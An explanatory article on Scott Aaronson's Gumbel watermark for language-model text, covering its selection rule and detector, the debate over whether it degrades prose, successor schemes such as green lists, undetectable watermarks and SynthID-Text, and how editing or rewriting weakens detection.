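# Scott Aaronson's cryptographic watermark for language model text

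## What is Aaronson's watermark, and how does it work?

Aaronson's watermark is a method of marking a large language model's text so that anyone with a secret key can later test whether a text came from that model. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing, devised it in the autumn of 2022 while on leave at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. A language model already picks its words partly at random, and the watermark replaces the random numbers with numbers derived from the key. It adds no hidden characters and doesn't change the model. Researchers usually call it the Gumbel watermark, after the statistical technique it uses.

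### Origin and purpose

Aaronson first described the scheme publicly in late 2022, in a talk to a student club that he posted as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. He was concerned about students who hand in a model's essays as their own, governments that could flood blogs with pro-war comments without paying anyone to write them, and people who might imitate someone's style to incriminate that person. Trolls had been impersonating other people on his blog, and in 2023 he told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that this had partly inspired the idea. All these abuses depend on hiding the model's part in the text, so Aaronson reasoned that a tool for revealing it would work against most of them at once.

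Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens (roughly, words) seemed to give a reasonable signal. OpenAI never deployed it, and Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. He explained in an August 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, that by the time he sat down to write one, other researchers had absorbed the idea and moved past it. The details come from his talks and from proofs that other people wrote out, including those in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a successor scheme.

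OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it could instead keep a copy of everything they produce and look up any suspect text. Aaronson accepted that a company might need such logs in serious criminal cases, but he saw two problems with using them as a general detector. The first is privacy. People edit what they copy, so a lookup has to match fragments as well as whole texts, and a service that confirms fragments lets a clever user find out what others have been doing with the model. Storing only a cryptographic fingerprint of each text, an idea that came up in the conversation with Filan, fails if somebody cuts a paragraph. The second problem is that a match proves little when anybody would have produced the same text, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

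He also doubted classifiers, programs that learn to tell machine prose from human prose by its style. He expected models to become harder to distinguish from human writers as they got better at predicting human writing. That forecast has proved less accurate. By August 2026, Aaronson was recommending Pangram, a commercial classifier, to colleagues as a first check on student work.

### Tokens, sampling and entropy

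A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the GPT models of 2022 had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. At each step, the neural network computes a probability for every token, given the text so far. Software outside the network then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get differently worded answers.

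A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. At temperature 1, the software uses them unchanged. Lower settings shift weight towards the most likely tokens, and at 0 the software always takes the top one, so the choice isn't random. Aaronson's scheme works at any temperature above zero, as he stressed in his 2025 talk *Theory and AI Alignment*. The scheme chooses tokens after the adjustment, so p_i below is the adjusted probability of token i.

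The next token is much more predictable at some points in a text than at others. In Aaronson's example, a GPT model gives "hill" a probability of more than 99 per cent after "The ball rolls down the". In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), both "overcast" and "grey" are likely after "The weather today was cold and". Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain, and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 0.90.

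The remaining ingredient is a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and an input and returns a number. Anyone with the key can recompute the number, but to everyone else the outputs look random. The formal definition in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Vaikuntanathan, Mantri and Wang, 2026), requires that no efficient algorithm, even one that can query the function, can tell it from a truly random function with an advantage above 2^(−λ). Here λ is a security setting, and the key must be at least λ bits long.

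### The selection rule

With these pieces in place, the algorithm is short.

1. The model computes the probability p_i of every candidate token i.
2. For each candidate, the software feeds the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate itself into the pseudorandom function. The result is a number r_i between 0 and 1. Aaronson used n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens) with n = 5, which means the candidate and the four tokens before it.
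3. The software computes r_i^(1/p_i) for each candidate and emits the token with the largest value.
4. The new token joins the text, and the process starts again.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a high power pushes it towards 0. An unlikely token has a large exponent 1/p_i, so it is chosen only if its r_i is very close to 1. When all candidates are equally likely, they have the same exponent, so the one with the highest r_i is chosen.

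Suppose the model gives three candidates the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pseudorandom function gives them the numbers 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90. The values to compare are:

- 0.50^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.315
- 0.80^(1/0.3) ≈ 0.475
- 0.90^(1/0.1) ≈ 0.349

The second token wins, although the first was twice as likely and the third had the highest r. To beat the second token, the first would have needed an r above about 0.64, and the third an r above about 0.93.

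Averaged over the random numbers, token i wins with probability exactly p_i, so the rule does not favour some tokens at the expense of others. To prove this, we treat the r_i as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which is how they look without the key, and write X_i for r_i^(1/p_i).

- X_i is at most x exactly when r_i is at most x^(p_i), and the probability of that is x^(p_i). The density of X_i is the derivative, p_i · x^(p_i − 1).
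- If X_i equals x, token i wins when all the other values fall below x. The probability of that is the product of the other tokens' x^(p_j). Since all the probabilities add up to 1, this product equals x^(1 − p_i).
- The probability that token i wins is therefore the integral from 0 to 1 of p_i · x^(p_i − 1) · x^(1 − p_i). The powers of x cancel, which leaves the integral of the constant p_i, and that is p_i.

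Aaronson told Filan that he found the rule by writing down the properties he wanted and working backwards, as in a calculus exercise.

Statisticians already knew this rule in another form, the Gumbel-max trick. To draw from a list of probabilities, they take a uniform random number r_i for each item, compute g_i = −ln(−ln r_i), and pick the item with the largest ln p_i + g_i. The numbers g_i follow the Gumbel distribution. Fu shows in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method* that the two rules agree. They agree because applying the function −ln(−ln x) to Aaronson's r_i^(1/p_i) gives ln p_i + g_i, and the function increases between 0 and 1, so it doesn't change which value is largest. In the example above, the three sums are about −0.14, 0.30 and −0.05, so the rule picks the second token again. Aaronson added the step of computing the r_i from a key and the preceding words, which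 lets someone else compute them again later.

### Detection

The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, which a student who copied an essay, for example, is unlikely to supply. Without the prompt, it can't reconstruct the probabilities p_i. It can still compute r for each token, because r depends only on the key, the token and the four tokens before it. Aaronson regards detection without the probabilities as the main technical problem that the scheme solved. Detection works just as well on an excerpt from the middle of an answer, except that the excerpt's first four tokens lack their context.

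The detector gives each token a score of ln(1/(1 − r)) and adds up the scores. An r of 0.80 scores about 1.6 and an r of 0.99 scores about 4.6, so tokens with r close to 1 add the most to the total.

In unmarked text, the r values are unrelated to the choice of words and behave like uniform random numbers. Each token's score then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the total score for a text of T tokens has a mean of T and a standard deviation of √T. As Sander and colleagues note, this total follows a gamma distribution exactly, so the operator can choose a false alarm rate for unmarked text in advance and calculate the threshold that gives it.

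In marked text, the winning tokens tend to have high r values. If the model gave the winning token probability p, the chance that its r is below x is x^(1/p), compared with x in unmarked text. With p = 1/2, r is distributed like the larger of two random numbers, and with p = 1/4, like the largest of four. The average score is then the harmonic number of 1/p, which is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 for p = 1/2 and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08, for p = 1/4. When 1/p is not a whole number, the average comes from a standard extension of the harmonic numbers.

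The table compares texts of 100 tokens, on the simplifying assumption that every token in a text had the same probability.

| Text of 100 tokens | Average total score | Standard deviation | Distance from the unmarked average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 100 | 10 | none |
| Marked, every token with p = 1 | 100 | 10 | none |
| Marked, every token with p = 1/2 | 150 | about 11 | 5 unmarked standard deviations |
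| Marked, every token with p = 1/4 | 208 | about 12 | nearly 11 unmarked standard deviations |

About six in a million unmarked texts of this length reach a score of 150. As the row for p = 1 shows, the method cannot distinguish marked from unmarked text where only one next token was possible, because both score alike.

Real text mixes all these cases, and entropy gives a way to sum over them. If H is the total entropy of the choices in a text of T tokens, the expected score of the marked text is at least

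T + (π²/6 − 1) · H,

where π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645. For a choice between two equally likely tokens the formula guarantees 1.447 against a true average of 1.5, so it gives little away there.

The bound also explains how much text a detector needs. If the entropy averages δ per token, the marked total over T tokens is at least 0.645 · δ · T above the unmarked average, while chance alone moves the total by about √T. The signal grows in proportion to length, but the noise grows only with its square root, so if the entropy halves, the text must be four times as long to be equally detectable. In Aaronson's theorem, the required length grows as (1/δ²) · log(1/α), where α is the acceptable probability of a wrong answer. Cutting that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the length.

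### Does the watermark make prose worse?

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude models would carry a descendant of this watermark. John Gruber, a technology writer, attacked the plan in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing and that a reader wants the best word at every point, but a watermark must sometimes choose a worse word over the model's best one. He wrote, "By definition it must make text worse", and said the only question is how much.

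Gruber had a different kind of scheme in mind, in which software sorts words into green and red lists and raises the chance of the green ones. That changes the model's probabilities and can lower the quality of the text, whereas Aaronson's rule leaves the probabilities unchanged. Goedecke gives an example in *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*. If a model prefers "overcast" to "grey" by 80 per cent to 20, readers get "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark. The proof above shows that this holds for every token. Daniel Jalkut, a friend of Gruber's, concluded in Bitsplitting's *AI Can't Adulterate its Own Writing* that the watermark is as likely to improve a given sentence as to spoil it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that the objection would be sound if models always gave the same output, because any mark would then have to change that output. But models' outputs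 vary, and Aaronson describes the original document as only ever "a cloud of probabilities".

In Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, Gruber accepted that models sample at random and that this improves their prose. He still thought it highly likely that randomness from a key does harm, because it serves a purpose other than good writing, though he said he was open to being proven wrong. But the purpose of a random number doesn't affect which word it selects. Anthropic compares the change to a board game in which players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. As Mowshowitz points out, ordinary sampling already uses a pseudorandom generator, so the watermark replaces one generator with another.

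Gruber's best remaining argument responds to Anthropic's statement that computer code carries less of the watermark because it often has to be exact. Gruber replies that good prose has to be exact too. But the selection rule treats code and prose the same way. When the model gives one word a probability close to 1, the rule nearly always picks that word. Someone who minds seeing "grey" a fifth of the time is objecting to sampling. Lowering the temperature would address that objection, but it would also make the prose more predictable and the watermark fainter.

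The proof therefore shows that Gruber is wrong about the choice of a single token, provided that the pseudorandom function is sound. He also objects to companies applying a signal that only they can check, a separate objection that can't be resolved by a theorem about quality.

### When the context repeats

The proof assumes fresh random numbers for every token, but the scheme does not always supply them, because the same key and the same preceding tokens always yield the same r_i. If a user sends one prompt twice, the model computes the same probabilities and the software computes the same numbers, so the software picks the same first token, then the same second token, and so on. In its plain form, the scheme therefore produces an identical text every time a prompt is repeated. This is a drawback for users that Gruber's essays do not mention.

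Repetition also causes problems within a single answer. When a run of four tokens recurs, each candidate for the next token gets the same number as before, so the earlier continuation tends to be chosen again. Sander and colleagues warn that this can make a text loop, though they find that contexts rarely repeat once the window covers three or more tokens. A longer window makes repeats rarer still, but editing one word then changes the numbers for more of the tokens after it. Aaronson's n = 5 is a compromise between a long window and n = 1, where the key would fix a list of favoured words that a reader might notice.

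Repeated contexts also reveal the watermark to people without the key. Cryptographers call a watermark undetectable when no efficient algorithm can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, however it chooses its queries. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that this demands more than preserving the probabilities of each token. Aaronson's scheme does not meet this standard, because someone could easily detect the mark by requesting the same long essay ten times and comparing the results. He told Filan that one could mix keyed choices with truly random ones, which restores some variety but weakens the mark. A patient tester would still notice it. If half the choices in a context are keyed, two words that the model rates as equally likely will appear in a 75 to 25 ratio over repeated draws from that context, always in favour of the same word. Aaronson said that users could not tell the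 difference without breaking the pseudorandom function, which is true for a single draw from each context but false for repeated draws. He credits the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir with the version that made it true for repeated draws as well.

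## How do other text watermarks build on it or differ from it?

Aaronson's scheme has three parts: numbers computed from the key and the preceding tokens, a rule that uses them to pick the next token, and a score for the detector. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) divides text watermarks in general into these parts. Some other watermarks change the rule, some change where the numbers come from, and one changes only the score.

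### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) appeared a few weeks after Aaronson's talk and uses a different rule. Before each token, the software uses a key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the simplest version, it never picks red tokens, which can make "Obama" impossible after "Barack". The softer version that people use adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the raw scores, so δ = 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by e², or about 7.4. The software then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and samples as usual.

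The detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The z-score expresses the excess of the actual count G in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(T · γ · (1 − γ)).

If the lists are equal in size, an unmarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens therefore has a z-score of 30/7.07, or about 4.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts exceed. With δ = 2 and a small open model, OPT-1.3B, their marked texts averaged about 160 green tokens in 200, and 98.4 per cent passed the threshold.

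The drawback is that this scheme changes the model's probabilities, even on average over keys. In the earlier example, the model gives "overcast" 80 per cent and "grey" 20. With δ = 2, the probability of "overcast" rises to 97 per cent if only "overcast" is green, and falls to 35 per cent if only "grey" is green. If both are green or neither is, it stays at 80. These four cases are about equally likely and average 73 per cent, so readers see the less likely word more often than they would without the watermark. Near-certain tokens are mostly still chosen, because their lead is too large for δ to overturn.

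In return, the operator can strengthen the mark by raising δ, an option Aaronson's rule lacks, and repeated prompts still get varied answers because the sampling stays random. But the bias makes the mark detectable without the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) describes a test by Gloaguen and colleagues that varies the words before a fixed choice and checks whether certain contexts consistently make one candidate less likely. To remove the bias, *BiMark* (2025) keeps the two lists but flips a coin to decide which one is green.

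### Undetectable watermarks

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) defined undetectability precisely in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. An efficient tester may be slightly more likely to report a watermark when querying the marked model than the unmarked one, but the difference in probability must shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter λ. Aaronson's scheme does not meet this definition whenever contexts repeat.

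Christ and colleagues treat text as a string of bits, about 17 for each token in GPT-4's vocabulary. For each bit, the software computes a keyed number u between 0 and 1 and writes a 1 if u is no larger than the model's probability of a 1. The detector scores ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0. An unmarked bit scores 1 on average, and a marked bit scores 1 plus its entropy. Totaled over a token, this excess is at least as large as in Aaronson's scheme, but the detector must add 17 scores per token, and the predictable bits add noise but no signal.

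The scheme is undetectable because of how it generates the numbers u. The software writes the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness and keeps a running total of how improbable its choices were, adding −log₂ p for each bit of probability p. When the total reaches λ, two answers have almost no chance of sharing the same opening, so the opening can act as a seed. The software then computes every later u by applying a pseudorandom function to the secret key, the opening and the position of the bit. If the total never reaches λ, the software doesn't watermark the answer.

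The detector has no record of where the opening ended, so it tries every possible prefix as the seed. A second version handles excerpts by starting a new seed each time the text has accumulated enough fresh entropy, and its detector tries every run of consecutive tokens.

This is also why detection needs a long unchanged block. If an editor alters one token inside a seed, the pseudorandom function returns unrelated numbers for everything that depended on that seed, so the block must contain a complete seed and enough marked text after it. With λ = 128 and one bit of entropy per token, the seed alone takes about 128 tokens, whereas Aaronson's detector needs only four intact tokens before each one it scores.

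### Aligning the text with a fixed sequence

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) removed the link between the random numbers and the preceding words. The provider and the detector share one long list of random numbers, called the key sequence. For each answer, the software picks a random starting point in the list and uses the next entry for each new token. The stronger of the paper's two versions uses Aaronson's selection rule in another form. It picks the token with the smallest −ln(r_i)/p_i, which is also the token with the largest r_i^(1/p_i).

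In the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, changing a word spoils only the evidence from that word, because the numbers for its neighbours don't depend on it. Insertions and deletions shift the text relative to the key sequence, so the detector looks for the best alignment between blocks of each, allowing for gaps. The researchers could still detect watermarked 35-token texts from two models after random edits to between 40 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Their scheme also avoids the loops that repeated contexts cause in Aaronson's. They could trigger those loops with requests such as a list of 20 movies.

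The work required for the search grows as m · n · k² for a text of m tokens, a key sequence of n entries and blocks of k tokens. With 500 tokens, 10,000 entries and blocks of 50, the search takes on the order of ten billion steps, while Aaronson's detector computes 500 scores.

The list also limits variety. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) points out that the starting point determines the whole answer to a given prompt. A list of 10,000 entries allows at most 10,000 different answers, and a user should expect a repeat after roughly 100 requests. A longer list helps but slows detection further. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) presents a successor designed to fix both problems.

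Kuditipudi and colleagues call their scheme distortion-free because a single text, averaged over keys, has exactly the model's probabilities. Golowich and Moitra show that a watermark can meet this definition and still be easy to notice. In their example, a model outputs random strings of bits, and the watermark picks one random string as its key and returns it for every request. Any single output has the right distribution, but a user who makes two requests gets the same string twice.

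### Pseudorandom codes

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) presents a way to combine undetectability with tolerance of errors. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it from a damaged copy. The redundancy normally gives the encoded message, or codeword, a visible structure, but Christ and Gunn's codewords look random to anyone without the decoding key. The software draws a fresh codeword for each answer and uses its bits in place of the model's random numbers. As a result, answers share no visible pattern, and the detector needs no seed from the text.

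In *Lecture 8*, Gao and Wang (2026) work through the rule for a model that outputs bits. Let p be the probability of a 1 and r the next bit of the codeword.

- If p is at least 1/2, the software writes 1 when r = 1. When r = 0, it writes 1 with probability 2p − 1.
- If p is below 1/2, the software writes 0 when r = 0. When r = 1, it writes 1 with probability 2p.

With p = 0.8, for example, a codeword bit of 1 always produces a 1, and a codeword bit of 0 produces a 1 with probability 0.6. These average to 0.8, as required. The text bit then matches the codeword bit 70 per cent of the time. It always matches when p = 0.5, and matches only half the time when the model is certain. The text therefore differs from the codeword even before anyone edits it, and the code has to tolerate both these errors and the ones that editing adds.

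The decoding key is a set of secret parity checks, each covering a few positions where the codeword's bits should add up to an even number. Random text passes about half the checks. If each bit of a damaged codeword is wrong with probability 0.1, the codeword passes a check on five positions about 66 per cent of the time, and over many checks the difference from 50 per cent becomes obvious. The checks must not be too short, or an attacker could find them by trying every combination of positions. Their secrecy depends on the assumption that learning parity with noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard.

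Christ and Gunn proved that their watermark can survive random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half. They also proved that it can survive random deletions, but only by assuming that the model's own deviations from the codeword behave like independent errors. Language doesn't fit that assumption well, because earlier words strongly influence later ones.

Golowich and Moitra's scheme tolerates a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions, even if an adversary chooses them. It treats each token as naming a position in a hidden codeword, so an insertion doesn't misalign the tokens after it. The scheme requires a vocabulary that grows with the security parameter, and text with high entropy per token.

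The entropy requirement is a serious obstacle, because many tokens in ordinary prose are nearly certain. At the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC), Mazor, Morgan and Pass reduced the requirement to one bit of entropy for a constant fraction of the tokens, however large the vocabulary, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* Their undetectable scheme withstands random substitutions of just under half the tokens. The guarantee for random deletions needs further assumptions, and the scheme is proven to withstand only a much smaller fraction of edits chosen by an adversary. In general, no scheme can withstand changes to more than half the tokens. If a model writes a sequence of equally likely "Zero" and "One" tokens, an editor who may change half of them can turn it into any of about half of all possible sequences. A detector that still found the watermark in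 those sequences would also find it in a large share of random text.

These results describe what happens as texts and security settings grow, not how many words a teacher would need to check an essay. Google DeepMind's design is the most thoroughly tested on that practical question.

### SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues describe in *Nature*, keeps Aaronson's way of seeding the random numbers but replaces his Gumbel selection rule with a knockout tournament between candidate tokens. In their experiments, the seed comes from the key and the last four tokens, the same context that Aaronson used.

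Suppose a model is choosing between "overcast", "grey" and "wet", and the tournament has three layers. The seed gives every token a pseudorandom value of 0 or 1 for each layer:

| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| wet | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. Say it draws "overcast" four times, "grey" three times and "wet" once, and pairs them at random as overcast–grey, overcast–overcast, wet–grey and overcast–grey.
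2. In layer 1, the higher value wins and a coin flip settles ties. "Grey" wins the first and last matches, "overcast" wins the second against itself, and "wet" wins the third on a coin flip.
3. In layer 2, "overcast" beats "grey", and "wet" beats the other "grey".
4. In layer 3, "overcast" beats "wet", and the software writes "overcast".

The winner's values are 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.67. The detector recomputes these values for every token in a text and averages them. The average should be near 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

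Each layer resembles a green list, with the tokens of value 1 as the green ones, but it leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. Let q be the total probability of the tokens with value 1. A token of value 1 wins every match against a token of value 0 and half of its matches against other tokens of value 1, so the layer multiplies its probability by 2 − q. The layer multiplies the probability of a token with value 0 by 1 − q. Averaged over keys, q is one half, and each token's factor averages 1. In the earlier example of "overcast" at 80 per cent, the four possible assignments of values give 96, 64, 80 and 80 per cent, which average 80, whereas the green list gave an average of 73.

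Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion draws, but the software can instead apply the two factors to the whole list of probabilities 30 times. Each layer uses up some of the entropy, so later layers add less to the signal. An operator can put more than two candidates in each match, which strengthens the mark but distorts the output.

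If the same four tokens come up again within an answer, the software samples the next token without the watermark. This step, called repeated context masking, makes the scheme distortion-free for a whole text as well as for each token. Dathathri and colleagues limited the guarantee to single texts because extending it to many would mean remembering contexts across answers, which takes more computation and weakens detection. Answers to the same prompt are therefore less varied than unmarked ones. They can still differ because the candidate tokens are drawn truly at random, whereas Aaronson's plain scheme gives identical answers to the same prompt.

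To compare the Gumbel and tournament selection rules fairly, Dathathri and colleagues ran both in the same system, with the same seeds and masking. They found the tournament easier to detect and its answers more varied. The ranking on detection is not settled, since Fernandez and colleagues found in a large 2025 comparison that the Gumbel watermark offered the best trade-off between detectability and quality.

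Google also tested SynthID-Text on live traffic to Gemini, its chatbot. User feedback on nearly 20 million responses, standard benchmarks and side-by-side human ratings all showed no loss of quality from the watermark. This is the strongest practical evidence that such a watermark doesn't make text worse, and it is consistent with the mathematics. The tests are weaker evidence about variety, because someone who rates one answer doesn't see the others the model might have given.

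Many providers speed up a large model with speculative sampling, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues give two ways to add a watermark to this process. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the system down, and the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

### A new detector for the old watermark

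It is also possible to leave Aaronson's text generation alone and improve the test. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, replaces the score ln(1/(1 − r)) with

min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − r)) − (2 − √ε),

where ε is ln(1/α)/T for a text of T tokens and an acceptable false positive rate α. The subtracted term makes the average score of unmarked text zero. As *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) notes, both scores use the same keyed numbers, but Lattimore's has a ceiling and Aaronson's does not. For 1,000 tokens and a false positive rate of one in a million, the first term stops rising at about 8.5.

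Below that ceiling, the new score rises much faster as r approaches 1. This helps when the model is usually confident but occasionally writes an unlikely token. Such a token's very high r is strong evidence of the watermark, but Aaronson's logarithm gives it too little weight. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 1 − β and β at every step. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the text length that Lattimore's detector needs grows roughly as 1/β when β is small, while Aaronson's bound grows roughly as 1/β².

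Lattimore also proves that no detector without access to the model can do much better, even with a different watermark of this general type. The proof assumes that the next-token distributions are drawn independently from a single source that treats all tokens alike. Neither assumption holds for language, where one word affects the choices for the next. In Lattimore's brief tests, the new detector beat Aaronson's on artificial examples built to suit the theory but did slightly worse on real language data.

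A more promising idea in the same paper is to give the detector a small model that estimates which tokens had plausible alternatives. The detector could ignore the nearly certain tokens, which add only noise. If one token in ten is an even choice between two words and the rest are certain, the required length falls by a factor of about ten, again apart from logarithmic factors.

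## How reliable is detection, and what happens when the text is changed?

A detector works best on a long, unedited passage in which the model often had several plausible words to choose from. Many real texts lack at least one of these properties.

### Unedited text

Detection is less reliable on short texts because the detector has too few token choices to add up. Suppose a model uses Aaronson's scheme to write a 20-token message, and each token it chooses had a probability of one half. The marked message scores 30 on average, against 20 for an unmarked one of the same length. But a detector that allows false positives in 1 per cent of unmarked messages needs a threshold of about 32, so it misses most of the marked ones. According to UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof*, the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content exempts texts under 200 tokens.

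Factual answers are difficult for a different reason. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work as *Principia*, and the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark can't influence the choice. Proofreading is similar, because the model copies most of the words from the user's draft and chooses only the corrections.

Anthropic expects code to carry less of the watermark than some other kinds of text, but Aaronson expects most code to have plenty of entropy, because programmers can choose variable names and spacing, write a+b or b+a, and solve the same small problem in several ways. They can both be right, because a file of code with little entropy per token can still have enough in total if it is long enough. If code has a third as much entropy per token as prose, Aaronson's detector needs about nine times as many tokens.

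Model settings can also affect reliability. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not reliably mark its text if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that limit the model to more likely tokens.

### OpenAI's tests of textGrain

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It adds a statistical signal to the model's word choices during generation, without hidden characters, and a detector later tests a passage for that signal. In the announcement, *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

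Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI set its detector to a false positive rate of 1 per cent and tested it on passages about psychology. The detector found the watermark in about 80 per cent of passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95 per cent of passages of 400 tokens. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible.

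The improvement from 80 to 95 per cent is slightly smaller than expected from simple statistics. If the scores follow a bell curve, a detector that finds 80 per cent of marked passages at this false positive rate has an average signal of about 3.2 standard deviations. Doubling the length multiplies the signal by √2, to about 4.5, which should raise detection to 98 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that passages differ in entropy, so some remain hard to detect even at 400 tokens.

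Other researchers have reported detecting watermarks in much shorter texts. Hamamoto (2026), in *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand*, cites the *Mark My Words* benchmark, in which 50 to 60 tokens were enough to detect a green-list watermark. That comparison is weak evidence about textGrain's quality, because the tests used different models and a green list can gain strength by distorting the model's probabilities. OpenAI reports that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tried, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo notes that the company gave no figures to support this.

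Editing sharply reduces detection. Hamamoto relays press reports that replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92 per cent to about 66 per cent. Rijo's headline figure is 17 per cent detection after changes to a quarter of the words. The 92 per cent rate before editing is well above the 80 per cent for 200-token psychology passages, so the editing test must have used longer passages or otherwise easier conditions. Detection rates for edited 200-token passages would probably be lower than these figures.

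### Why small edits matter so much

The effect of editing is easy to calculate for Aaronson's scheme and others that compute their random numbers from n-grams. With n = 5, changing one token spoils up to five scores, its own and those of the next four tokens. A spoiled score becomes an ordinary random score with the same average as in unmarked text, so it isn't evidence against the watermark.

Suppose an editor changes a share e of the tokens, scattered at random. A score survives only if all n tokens behind it are unchanged, and the probability of that is

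(1 − e)^n.

The share of the signal that remains is also (1 − e)ⁿ. If n is 5, about 59 per cent remains when e is 10 per cent, and about 24 per cent remains when e is 25 per cent.

The text length needed for detection then grows as one over the square of the surviving share, as it does with a loss of entropy. The table shows this growth and the approximate chance of detecting a 200-token text at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, again assuming that every original token had a probability of one half.

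| Tokens changed | Signal remaining | Length needed, compared with unedited text | Chance of detection at 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 times | over 99% |
| 5% | 77% | 1.7 times | over 99% |
| 10% | 59% | 2.9 times | about 93% |
| 25% | 24% | 18 times | about 25% |

Edits weaken the signal steadily, but the chance of detection stays high at first and then drops sharply, because a strong signal can weaken considerably before the score falls below the threshold. Ordinary prose has less entropy than this example, so its score would fall below the threshold after fewer edits.

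The damage to the watermark also depends on where the edits fall. Changing 100 tokens at random in a 1,000-token essay removes about 41 per cent of the signal. Rewriting a single block of 100 tokens spoils only 104 scores and removes about 10 per cent. A student who writes a new introduction to a copied essay therefore weakens the watermark less than one who swaps a word in every sentence.

A smaller n would preserve more of the signal after editing, with 81 per cent surviving a 10 per cent edit when n = 2, but contexts would repeat more often, causing the problems described earlier. The formula doesn't explain OpenAI's results, because they measure how many passages the detector found rather than how much of the signal survived. They also depend on textGrain's design and the choice of passages.

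Adding unmarked text also weakens the evidence. For example, a marked passage of 200 tokens that scores 100 points above the unmarked average is, on its own, about 7 standard deviations above that average. Inside a human essay of 2,000 tokens, the same 100 points amount to only 2.2 standard deviations, because the other 1,800 tokens add noise. The detector can avoid this by testing each part of the essay separately, but every extra test adds another chance of a false positive.

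### Rewriting and translation

A full rewrite by another model or a person removes the mark, because the new words have no connection to the key. The technology news site The Decoder (2024) reported OpenAI's assessment that its earlier, unreleased watermark held up well against minor changes but poorly against translation and rewriting by another model. Aaronson considers this weakness the central technical drawback of schemes like his.

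Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite erases its watermark, but adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That defence works better for some uses than others. A publisher who cares about wording may not object to a fully rewritten article, but a teacher might, because the argument, structure and examples could all still come from the model.

### The impossibility theorem

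Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether any watermark could withstand a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly lowering the quality of the output. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions:

1. The attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt.
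2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and a feasible number of these changes is enough to turn one good answer into a nearly random choice among all of them.

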